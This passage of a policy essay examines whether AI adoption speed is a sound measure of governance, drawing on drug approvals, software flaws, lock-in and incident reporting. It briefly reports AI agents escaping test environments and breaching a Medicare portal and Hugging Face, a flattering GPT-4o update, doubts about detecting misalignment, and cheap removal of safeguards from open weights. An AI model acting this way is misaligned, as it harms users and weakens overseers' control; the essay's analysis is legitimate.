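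Carpenter then corrected the figures to 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. This lowered the ratio between the groups from nearly 5:1 to 3:1. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings but said the FDA had missed many too. The percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few can change the result noticeably.

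Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) used a larger dataset and again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that this analysis contained errors and ignored other obvious differences between the drugs. When they corrected the errors and adjusted for those differences, the link between approval just before a deadline and safety problems was no longer robust or statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had already answered Carpenter on the agency's behalf in 2008, which is a reason to read the reply with some care, but not to dismiss it.

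Two later studies make the link with deadlines more believable. In the study of 222 drugs, those approved close to a deadline had safety events at 1.9 times the rate of others. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* that approvals in several countries surge in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays. Drugs approved in these surges are associated with more hospitalizations and deaths, especially the drugs that regulators rushed the most. These dates are unrelated to a drug's chemistry, so the pattern is harder to explain by differences between the drugs. Regulators seem to hurry to meet informal output targets, and an official target for the speed of AI adoption might well have a similar effect on the people who check AI systems.

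Any harm, however, seems to come from cutting short the reviews that need more time, rather than from speed alone. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), the published version of the 222-drug study, reports that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of safety events. Their applications may have been the clearest, which would let reviewers finish quickly and safely. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), from a Washington think tank that generally favours faster innovation, also presents research on FDA reforms as a sign that approval can be both quick and safe.

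The most important figure for the fourth premise is the median time from approval to first safety event, which was 4.2 years among the affected drugs. Drug companies must report side effects to the FDA, which keeps a national database of them, and few AI products have a comparable system. AI products also change much faster than drugs. If a hazard in an AI model took four years to discover, the model would probably be obsolete by then, and its successors might have inherited the fault.

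### Hazards in AI that is already in use

Epic's sepsis tool shows how such a hazard can stay hidden in a field that watches closely for mistakes. Hundreds of hospitals switched it on, which they could do without FDA approval. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the tool on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. It raised an alert in 18% of those stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. The patients it flagged whom doctors had not already treated in time made up only 7% of those with sepsis.

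Doctors probably wouldn't have noticed this just by using the software. A doctor who treats a patient for sepsis that the software missed has no reason to think it is broken, since no tool catches everything. Frequent false alarms are annoying, but doctors are used to them. The failure became clear only when researchers compared thousands of alerts with what had happened to the patients.

Epic had missed the problem in its own tests because the model relied on doctors' orders for antibiotics, which come too late in real use to give a useful warning. The tool also fits poorly with the view in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that safety concerns already hold back AI in the most consequential work. It was already part of the software that hospitals used for their records, so adopting it took very little effort.

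In the autumn of 2026, AI tools exposed a much larger stock of old hazards. They found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, and then in Java, which many big companies depend on. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes the rush to patch them. Programmers had written the faulty code before anyone used AI to search it, so these hazards had built up through the spread of ordinary software. AI revealed the flaws so quickly that organizations everywhere had to fix them at once.

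Repairs on that scale caused problems of their own. An internal network at the US National Security Agency went down on 17 November. The director of national intelligence said systems had failed to restart after the PHP patches, though the agency spoke only of routine maintenance. Microsoft said its worldwide outage a few days earlier had nothing to do with AI, but the outage did come from a "latent defect" in a fix that the company had begun to install in the summer. A repair can therefore add hazards, especially when engineers have to make it in a hurry.

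Finding flaws faster doesn't help much if people can't fix them at the same rate. Grantham-Philips and colleagues quote the security researcher Justin Cappos of New York University, who thinks AI is better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them. They also cite a Google report that attackers use AI to work backwards from a published patch to the flaw it repairs, so releasing a patch puts every organization that hasn't installed it in more danger. AI has raised the number of known hazards and shortened the time before they do harm, while the number of people who can install a patch safely has probably grown much less.

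Nobody can say how much debt there is in the most capable AI models themselves. Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 report on its own models that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning an AI system pursuing aims its developers didn't intend, was low. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed that conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought it was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and they gave less credit to safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

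Their review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. The finding still counts against the fourth premise. A model may do little damage because its safeguards work or only because it isn't very capable. Its record will be equally clean either way, but if the cause is low capability, that record is no evidence of how safe its successor will be.

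A company can also pass a danger point without recognizing it. In November, after a second assessment with much more access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a more concrete failure of oversight, in which the company did not discover a January breach until August.

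### When wide use brings hazards to light

Supporters of fast diffusion can fairly reply that people find hazards sooner when more of them use a technology (learning by doing). A country that holds back may keep its hazards just as long and know less about them. The chatbot that Microsoft released in its Bing search engine in February 2023, for example, became hostile and erratic in long conversations, which its developers apparently hadn't expected anyone to have. Users found this out within days, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations almost immediately. A year later, users noticed that Google's Gemini image generator got historical figures badly wrong, and Google suspended its ability to generate pictures of people.

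Wide use makes rare harms easier to detect. If a drug has a side effect that strikes one person in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 people has only about a one-in-four chance of including a case. Once a million people take the drug, about 100 of them will have the side effect. If it is also unusual, doctors will start to ask questions, as they did about the limb defects that thalidomide caused, although even that took about four years.

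Wide use of a product is a poor way to detect harms that also happen without it. More than 80 million people took the painkiller Vioxx, which came onto the market in 1999. It raised the risk of heart attacks, but heart attacks are common, and nobody can tell by examining a patient whether a painkiller caused one. A trial aroused suspicion in 2000, and a later trial persuaded the manufacturer to withdraw the drug in 2004. The later trial had only about 2,600 participants, but half of them took a placebo, so it could establish a risk that use by tens of millions of people had not.

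Even when users notice a harm at once, someone still has to fix it. Suppose that, in the invented example, repair capacity grows with use, perhaps because users report faults and their subscriptions pay for engineers. If people can fix 20 hazards a year plus another 5 for every million people who already use the product, capacity rises from 25 in the first year to 175 in the fifth, and no backlog ever forms. If each million users add only 2 repairs a year, the backlog still reaches 114 hazards by the end of year five. Fast diffusion can produce the repairs it needs, but only if use leads to repairs about as fast as it adds hazards.

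The Bing chatbot met that condition easily, because the fault was obvious to users who ran into it, Microsoft's reputation was suffering, and one change on its servers protected everyone. Epic's tool met it poorly, because hospitals had many separate installations, patients bore the harm, and the fault was exposed mostly by one outside study. Many other uses of AI cause harms that look like ordinary bad luck or poor work. In those cases, more users will mostly mean more harm until somebody compares results with and without the AI. The university students whose grades fell when they had an AI tutor could not have known that the tutor was responsible, and neither could their teachers, because grades vary from class to class for many reasons. Researchers found out by comparing them with students in the same course who didn't have one.

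## Whether wide use makes it harder to change course

Whether people can fix a harm from AI once they discover it depends partly on what adopters have built around the technology by then. A university can switch off an AI tutor before the next term once researchers know it is lowering grades. If every mistake with AI were that easy to undo, the fourth premise of the case for speed would still hold in the weaker form that people could fix harms even if they showed up late.

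### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, people can easily change or stop it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his account of what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Both difficulties arise because people learn about a technology by using it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, points out that the use that reveals a technology's effects also builds it into social and economic life.

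Writers mostly cite Collingridge for the dilemma, but he also proposed ways out of it. He advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people would discover quickly and could fix cheaply, and keeping alternatives available so that nobody depends on a single technology. When nobody knows what a fix would cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them wastes less money. His warning signs of an inflexible technology included long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialized infrastructure.

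By these signs, some parts of AI are easier to change than others. A clinic can install a program that transcribes doctors' notes in a few weeks and cancel the subscription later. The data centres and leading models behind the program are enormous, expensive and controlled by a few companies. Collingridge also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Planners expect demand for electricity to grow, so they build extra power stations to be safe. Consumers then adjust to the larger supply, and the forecast seems to have been right. A government that subsidizes AI because it expects everyone to need it could confirm its own forecast in the same way.

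Collingridge's remedy has drawbacks, since a system of many small units usually loses economies of scale. Genus and Stirling also fault him for not explaining how to identify the people a technology affects, or how those people could gain influence over it. But the remedy doesn't require slow adoption. In the earlier two-period example, immediate full use was the best choice when it could be reversed without loss, so anything that makes reversal easier strengthens the case for speed.

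The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes a similar problem in its preliminary report. It says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because they need evidence to make important decisions but may get it too late to act. The panel attributes the dilemma to the pace of AI development, whereas Collingridge emphasized how other things come to depend on a technology. The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and discusses responses such as tracking how systems behave after release. Such tracking would bring evidence sooner, but it wouldn't make a bad system easier to remove.

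### How a technology gets locked in

Economists call it lock-in when people keep using a technology, even if an alternative is better, because switching costs too much. The simplest cause is sunk investment, which kept many American factories using shafts and belts long after electric motors arrived. In *Path Dependence*, Puffert calls this the most trivial form of dependence on the past, because it ends when the old equipment wears out.

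Network effects can last much longer. They arise when each user makes a technology more valuable to the next. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled people who arrive one at a time and choose between two techniques, A and B. In one version, the value of each technique to a newcomer depends only on how many people have already adopted it:

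| Earlier adopters of the technique | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A to the next adopter | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Value of B to the next adopter | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first person chooses A because it is worth 10 to them and B is worth only 4. Each choice of A makes it worth slightly more to the next person, while B is still worth 4, so everyone chooses A. If the values rise steadily between the points in the table, 100 people get a total of 1,495 from A, but they would have got 1,885 if they had all chosen B.

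The cost of changing course rises with use. Suppose a government pays each newcomer just enough to make B as attractive as A. If the government starts before anyone has adopted A, it has to pay 20 people a total of 63, after which B can compete without help. If it starts once 90 people have adopted A, it has to pay 50 people a total of about 383, six times as much.

AI probably has weaker network effects than the telephone, since a chatbot doesn't become much more useful to someone when their neighbours have it too. The effects could be stronger where many programs work with only one company's model.

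Skills can also lock people in. David (1985) argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that this happened with typewriters. In the 1890s, manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists who had learned to touch type on QWERTY could not easily switch to another layout, so makers of rival machines adopted QWERTY. They offered one alternative less and less, although the ten letters in its main row can spell over 70% of English words.

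With AI, the larger danger may be that people lose the skills they would need to do without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before the clinics adopted it and in 22% afterwards. The study was not randomized, and a heavier workload might explain some of the fall. If lost skill was the cause, switching off the AI would leave patients worse off, at least for a while, than if the clinics had never adopted it.

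Other systems may also come to depend on a technology. Over half of the world's railway routes use a track width that the engineer George Stephenson carried over from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. Puffert explains that railways replace their tracks and trains at different times, and each replacement has to fit what is already there. The track width has therefore outlasted all the original equipment.

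Finally, a widely used technology gains political supporters. When the US government restricted new foreign-made drones in December 2025, police departments, farmers, builders and power companies already relied on drones from the Chinese company DJI, so they had a reason to resist further restrictions. Experts can become supporters too. Collingridge's example was Robert Kehoe, the leading authority in the 1930s on lead in the environment, whose findings determined a limit for safe exposure that was wrong. Kehoe's laboratory depended on money from companies that made or used lead.

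### How often lock-in does harm

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, doubt that markets often get stuck with a technology that people know to be worse and could feasibly replace. If technique B in Arthur's example has an owner who foresees its value, the owner can sell it at a loss to early customers and recover the money from later ones. If switching would cost more than it gained, keeping the existing technology is the efficient choice. And if nobody could have known at the time that B would turn out better, Liebowitz and Margolis regard the choice of A as regrettable but not inefficient.

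Liebowitz and Margolis also questioned David's best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard. David had cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on a rival keyboard, the Dvorak, paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis found the experiments dubious and pointed to studies that put the Dvorak's advantage at no more than 2 to 6%. On that evidence, typists may keep QWERTY simply because it is good enough. But Puffert says that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's explanation of how QWERTY became the standard.

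Their argument is a good reason not to treat every entrenched technology as a mistake, but it is less reassuring about AI. The errors they excuse as unforeseeable are the ones that worried Collingridge. David likewise thought lock-in could matter because it may happen before anyone knows how the alternatives would turn out. Even without that knowledge, a government can influence how heavily people commit to a technology early on.

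The market remedy also requires somebody to profit from the better alternative. In Arthur's example, the owner of B can profit because the adopters enjoy its benefits. If a technology harms third parties instead, as many of the unfixed hazards in the previous section do, customers may not pay extra for a safer product. Delay also makes the remedy harder. An owner who could have established B for 63 at the start would need about 383 after 90 people had chosen A, and would have fewer potential customers left to recover it from.

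### The slow move to IPv6

The internet's addressing system shows how the systems that depend on a technology can hold back even a change that engineers agree on. The older version, IPv4, has room for about 4.3 billion addresses, fewer than one for each person on earth. Engineers designed a replacement, IPv6, in 1998, with room for 2^128 addresses. Ford reports in *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* that the share of people reaching Google's services over IPv6 first passed half on 28 March 2026, at 50.10%.

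Other measures of IPv6 use are lower than Google's. Shopifreaks' *Google data shows IPv6 carried 50.1% of internet traffic* (2026) also gives 40% from the network company Cloudflare and 43% from APNIC, which distributes internet addresses in Asia and the Pacific. Thottungal Valapu and Heidemann point out in *Towards a Non-Binary View of IPv6 Adoption* (2026) that APNIC measures whether people's connections can use IPv6 or prefer it, not how much of their traffic uses it. Google's figure covers only its own services.

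A device that has only an IPv6 address can't communicate directly with one that has only an IPv4 address. A network that adopts IPv6 therefore usually has to keep IPv4 running too, and it gains little until others follow. Engineers also found a way for all the devices in a home or office to share one public IPv4 address, which made the shortage of those addresses bearable.

An earlier change went much faster. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, connected only a few hundred computers when its managers moved it to IPv4 on 1 January 1983. They had allowed about a year for the transition, and most of the stragglers caught up within months. Central control also made the change easier, because the US Department of Defense ran the network and could cut off anyone who refused. Wide use has since removed that advantage too, because nobody has authority over all the networks that make up the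 internet.

Liebowitz and Margolis could fairly argue that the slow move to IPv6 has been sensible. Sharing addresses was cheaper than replacing working equipment early, and the internet kept growing. The obstacles to switching would be far more serious if IPv4 had a dangerous fault that every network needed to fix quickly.

### Chinese models in American companies

In November 2026, two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, warned that American companies were becoming dependent on Chinese open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run. In their joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee had warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural phone companies kept buying it because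 it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

Smalley (2026) writes in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the report warns removing Chinese models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairmen do expect AI to follow the pattern of Huawei, where removal took that long, but they write that replacing AI models specifically "can take months of work".

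A timescale of months seems more plausible for a single company, because firms already switch models when it suits them. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Thomson Reuters had adapted one of Alibaba's Qwen models to review documents, a task for which it had previously used Anthropic's Claude. According to a July article in Fortune (2026), the startup Lindy had reportedly dropped Anthropic's tools altogether in favour of models from DeepSeek. Both companies moved towards Chinese models, but moving away from them would presumably involve much of the same work.

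These cases don't show that the whole country could switch in months. Each company changed when it was ready and had the engineers to do it, whereas a ban would force thousands of firms to change at once. It is also hard to judge how much these companies rely on the models. Cheng's *China's cheap AI flood* (2026) reports that Airbnb told CNBC its use of Chinese open-weight models was "limited". Yet Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), summarizing the chairmen's report, says an Airbnb assistant that runs on Qwen handles roughly 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts. Both statements could be true if Airbnb uses AI for many other things.

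The chairmen's strongest point is that the models are hard to find. A Huawei radio stays on its tower, but anyone who downloads a model can adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. Some companies may be unable to obey an order to remove Chinese models because they don't know they have any. The chairmen recommend listing the AI components in each product and building American open-weight models. Those models would keep options open, as Collingridge advised, by giving companies a cheap alternative.

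### Hosted models and downloaded weights

Whether anyone can recall a model depends largely on where it runs. A hosted model, like the Bing chatbot, runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can change or withdraw it for everyone at once. In April 2025, OpenAI took days to reverse an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering.

The UN panel notes that producers of open-weight models can't revoke access, monitor use or intervene in misuse once people have downloaded the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the producer finds a dangerous flaw, a corrected version helps only the people who choose to install it. Users can also remove the safeguards, which the House chairmen say costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

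The panel also counts it as an advantage that downloaded models can't be recalled, because users can keep sensitive data to themselves and a foreign supplier can't cut them off. The chairmen worry that Chinese developers will exploit American dependence by tightening licences, and that Beijing may restrict foreign access to its best models. Copies that companies have already downloaded would still run, so a cut-off would mainly deprive them of later versions, whereas a company that depends on a hosted model could lose it overnight. Downloaded weights therefore help individual companies carry on as planned, but they also make it harder for a society to change course.

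Users' objections may make it hard for a provider to withdraw even a model it hosts itself. In April 2025, OpenAI had to correct GPT-4o's flattery of users. In August, it removed the model from ChatGPT when it introduced a successor. Many users protested, including some who had become emotionally attached to GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days.

Adoption surveys don't distinguish between hosted models and downloaded ones, so two countries with the same level of use could differ greatly in their ability to deal with a dangerous fault.

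### Leaded petrol, CFCs and the 737 MAX

People have reversed or repaired some very widely used technologies. Three of the best-known cases took very different lengths of time.

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs (gases used in refrigerators and spray cans) | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use from | 1923 | About 1930 | 2017 |
| Early warning | 1924, when workers making the lead additive died | 1974, when two chemists predicted damage to the ozone layer | October 2018, when the first plane crashed |
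| Major official action | American limits from 1973 | American ban on most spray-can uses in 1978, world treaty in 1987 | Worldwide grounding in March 2019 |
| Outcome | Gone from American roads by 1996 and from the world's by 2021 | Rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996, others by 2010 | Repaired planes returned from late 2020 |
| Time from warning to outcome | 72 years in the United States, 97 worldwide | 22 years in rich countries, 36 worldwide | About 2 years |

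Leaded petrol took longest mainly because its harm to the public was hard to see. Everyone breathed in a little lead, and for decades industry paid for much of the research on whether it mattered. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that people had far more lead in their bodies than was natural. But new American limits on other pollutants in exhaust fumes helped the change most. They led carmakers to fit catalytic converters, and because lead ruins these converters, an industry that had promoted leaded petrol now needed unleaded petrol. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990.

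CFCs were also used all over the world, but governments got rid of them in about a third of the time. A few chemical companies made most of them, and the largest, DuPont, produced about a quarter of the world's supply. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which made the danger much harder to dispute. Companies could develop substitutes, and rich countries set up a fund to help poorer ones switch. Even with production ended, scientists don't expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 state until about 2066. Some of the substitutes also turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases.

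The 737 MAX was the easiest case, with one manufacturer and fewer than 400 planes in service, all of them on official registers. Airlines had other aircraft to fly. China grounded the planes the day after the second crash, in March 2019, and the United States followed two days later. But the authorities could have acted sooner. After the first crash, the American regulator estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The regulator let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and 157 people died in the second crash.

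The three cases suggest that the number of users matters less than whether there are substitutes, few producers, clear evidence of harm and an authority able to act. But people eventually changed course in all three, so the cases don't show how often such attempts fail. Coal still produces about a third of the world's electricity, decades after scientists established that it damages people's lungs and the climate.

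A hosted chatbot with an obvious fault resembles the 737 MAX, because its one producer can reach every copy and customers can use a rival in the meantime. An open-weight model that slightly worsens decisions in thousands of products is more like leaded petrol, because the harm is hard to see and no single company can stop it. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission order a company to withdraw a general-purpose model, but the order would not remove copies that others have downloaded.

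### Whether users help to correct mistakes

Supporters of fast diffusion can argue that wide use makes correction easier in some ways, because it creates experts who understand a technology and a public that wants it fixed. Some evidence supports this. After the 1974 warning about CFCs, many Americans stopped buying spray cans that contained them, and sales fell well before the ban. After Heartbleed, a dozen large technology companies that relied on OpenSSL and similar free software pledged more than $3 million to support it. Thomson Reuters could replace Claude partly because its engineers had learned enough about AI to adapt a model themselves.

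But the public has to notice the harm and have an alternative. Shoppers could switch to roll-on deodorant as soon as they heard about the ozone layer, whereas drivers used leaded petrol for half a century without much protest. The money for OpenSSL came only after the Heartbleed flaw had become a worldwide emergency. Users may also demand that a correction be reversed, as they did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

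People also gain less expertise from using a technology that somebody else runs. The UN panel finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models. It warns that countries relying on foreign models may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards. A country where most people chat with a foreign company's model could therefore have a high adoption rate but hardly anyone able to repair or replace that model. Another country with half as many users might be better prepared for a serious fault if its own engineers had practice testing models and switching between them.

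## Other measures that could judge AI governance

A government that counts AI users could also measure how often AI harms people, how long it takes people to notice, and whether hospitals and companies could cope if they had to switch a model off. These figures are harder to collect than adoption rates and have their own weaknesses.

### Who would report, what, and who would check

In November 2026, as Washington debated whether to slow AI development, Esmer and Ozel argued that the debate should be about measurement instead. They want a standardized, independently verified system for tracking AI's harms, so that companies count the same events in the same way and nobody has to rely on a company's own account of its record.

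The best-known public databases don't yet share a definition of an AI incident. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near harms, while the OECD's monitor has a separate category, hazards, for events that could plausibly have led to harm. Anyone setting up an official system would have to choose a definition and decide who reports incidents and who checks the reports. Other writers have suggested ways to do this.

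Most existing rules require the developers of the most powerful models to report incidents. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, propose that companies disclose serious AI failures to investors under American securities rules, as they already do for cyberattacks. This could also cover companies that only use AI, such as a listed bank. But neither approach covers everyone who might need to report an incident. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, describe a University of Toronto experiment in which freely available models, running on local machines, powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. The developer of such a model might never learn of an attack, so victims and outside researchers would also need a way to report it.

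Current laws set a high bar for what developers must report. California gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and from the start of 2027 New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, find that no case of AI agents breaking out of their test environments has clearly met these states' definition. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends extending reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends specifying which data developers must keep, because investigators can't reconstruct a failure if the company has deleted the logs.

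GovAI wants independent investigations of cases that are serious enough, and follow-up to confirm that developers make the repairs they promise. Germer's *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (2026) compares this to auditing and argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. But independence is hard to secure. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

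### Five candidate measures

A government would need more than a record of harms to judge its rules. The table lists five measures that could replace speed or be used alongside it.

| Measure | What officials would record | Example of a problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Verified benefit per user | Average gain compared with similar people who don't have the AI, checked by an outsider | A tutor that lowers students' grades |
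| Incidents per unit of use | Serious harms divided by miles, hours or tasks | A product that does more harm per task after an update |
| Time to detection | Time from the first harm until someone recognizes it | A hospital alarm that misses most cases |
| Time to repair | Time from detection until a fix reaches the people at risk | A known flaw that most clinics haven't patched |
| Tested ability to withdraw | Results of drills in which an organization switches a system off | An office that can't work without one company's model |

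Detection and repair times need to be measured separately because a single figure for the whole period would not show which part of the response was slow. A company may lack the monitoring to notice a breach, or it may notice and then do little. Fischer and Presta recount that OpenAI discovered one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare, but waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized.

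Time to detection is a flawed measure because officials can calculate it only for harms that somebody has found. When AI tools exposed old faults in PHP and Java in the autumn of 2026, the average age of newly found hazards presumably rose, even though finding them was an improvement. Officials would therefore need to publish the number of hazards found alongside their age.

An organization can practise withdrawing an AI system, much as it holds fire drills. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) describes what amounted to an unplanned test in June 2026, when a US export control directive led Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shortly after their release. The suspension shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model on government orders, but few customers could have come to depend on models that new. A more demanding drill would be to switch off a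 model that a hospital had used for two years and record how well the staff managed without it.

### How aviation reads growth and safety together

Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes how supporters of a national AI incident database often point to aviation. Aviation officials divide accidents by departures, so they can tell whether flying is getting safer even as people fly more. The latest official figures, from the United Nations' civil aviation agency, ICAO, cover scheduled commercial flights in all but small aeroplanes. The figures for 2023 are from ICAO (2025).

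| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 66 | 95 | 85 |
| Accidents per million departures | 1.87 | 2.56 | 2.2 |
| Deaths | 72 | 296 | 387 |

Airlines made about 38 million flights in 2025, more than the year before, and had fewer accidents. The accident rate fell by nearly 13%. Fatal accidents fell from ten to four, but deaths rose by 31%, mainly because 260 people died in a single crash. Traffic alone shows growth, the accident rate shows better safety, and the number of deaths shows a bad year. All three are accurate, so ICAO publishes them together.

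A single year's figures can establish little. The accident rate in 2025 was lower than in 2024 but higher than in 2023. If airlines could expect seven fatal accidents in a typical year, chance alone would quite often produce ten or four. Even in aviation, the counts also depend on definitions. For 2025, the airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, while ICAO counted 85, four of them fatal, presumably because the two organizations include different flights and different kinds of damage.

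Aviation also has trouble fixing safety problems. ICAO lists resolving known safety issues among the greatest weaknesses of national regulators, and AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* notes IATA's concern that late accident investigations hold back improvements.

For AI, the first difficulty is finding a unit of use equivalent to the departure. Self-driving cars have one in miles driven, which California makes companies report along with collisions. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used those miles to calculate incident rates in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They had no comparable data for deepfakes, so they estimated use from the number of programmers who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake programs, with each bookmark losing half its weight after two years. A chatbot's provider could count conversations or hours, but each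 kind of use would need its own rate, because an hour of help with recipes carries much less risk than an hour in which an agent moves money between accounts.

Late reports can also make a fast-growing product look safer than it is. In the public database that Abraham and colleagues studied, incidents involving self-driving cars appeared an average of 170 days after they happened. Suppose every incident with some AI product takes that long to appear and use of the product doubles every year. This month's reports describe harm from a time when use was about 72% of its present level, so anyone who divides them by current use will underestimate the incident rate by about 28%. If use quadruples every year, the error is almost half.

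### Two regimes compared

In an invented example, two countries have 100 million people each and differ only in their AI rules. Under Regime X, 60% of people use AI, there are 12 serious incidents a year per million users, and repairs take 18 months. Under Regime Y, 40% use AI, there are 3 serious incidents a year per million users, and repairs take 2 months.

| | Regime X | Regime Y |
|---|---|---|
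| Users | 60 million | 40 million |
| Serious incidents a year | 720 | 120 |
| Time from detection to repair | 18 months | 2 months |
| Known hazards awaiting repair at any time | 1,080 | 20 |

The backlog in the last row is the yearly number of incidents multiplied by the repair time in years. This calculation assumes that each incident reveals a separate hazard and that the numbers are steady. X ranks first on speed alone if both countries started at the same time, but Y does far better on the other measures in the table, with a sixth of X's incidents and less than a fiftieth of its backlog.

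Whether X deserves first place depends on how much people gain from AI. Let b be the yearly benefit per user in dollars and c the cost of an incident in millions of dollars. X is better overall if

60b − 720c > 40b − 120c

which simplifies to b > 30c. If an incident costs $10 million, AI has to be worth more than $300 a year to each user. At $500 a year, X would be ahead by $4 billion.

The calculation so far excludes repair time. Suppose each hazard does another $1 million of damage for every month it remains unrepaired. An incident then costs $28 million under X and $12 million under Y, and the benefit needed to justify X's ranking rises from $300 to $936. At a benefit of $500 a year, Y is now ahead by about $8.7 billion. The slow repairs affect the result more than the difference in incidents does.

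The relevant benefit is the one to X's 20 million extra users. If the keenest people adopt first, as in the earlier example of subsidized hospitals, the extra users will gain less than average, and a survey of all users would overstate their benefit. But the comparison could also be unfair to X. If its users spend four times as many hours with AI as Y's do, the two countries have the same number of incidents per hour, and X's users may well be benefiting more from AI.

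### Missing reports and flattering figures

Y's good record might also reflect poor reporting. If only a quarter of its incidents are reported, its true rate is 12 per million users, the same as X's. Leaving repair aside, X would then do better than Y if its extra users gained more than $120 a year each.

Some victims can't report harm because they don't know AI was involved. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, finds that people are often unaware of AI that affects their rights, such as systems that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause. Companies often don't know about incidents either. Matias and Zhang point out that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, other developers looked for similar incidents and found some they had missed.

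Better reporting makes a country's record look worse at first, so a minister judged on the incident rate has a reason to resist it, as does a company that expects bad publicity. GovAI suggests trying safe harbours, which protect companies from some penalties if they report early and candidly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes compulsory disclosure of severe incidents, plus a voluntary, anonymous database like the one NASA runs for aviation. Auditors could also inspect a random sample of companies. If they found 40 incidents where the companies had reported 10, officials could estimate the true national total by multiplying the reported figure by about four.

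Once careers and contracts depend on these measures, Goodhart's law will apply to them as it does to adoption. A company could halve its incident rate by giving a free chatbot to millions of casual users who run little risk. It could shorten its average repair time by fixing trivial faults first. It could also argue for convenient definitions. Cofone (2026) observes in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that AI providers, rather than regulators, increasingly set the standards for measuring their own systems. Using several measures helps somewhat, since fixing trivial faults first would leave the dangerous ones in the backlog. Officials could also publish the age of the oldest serious hazard, which a company can reduce only by fixing that hazard.

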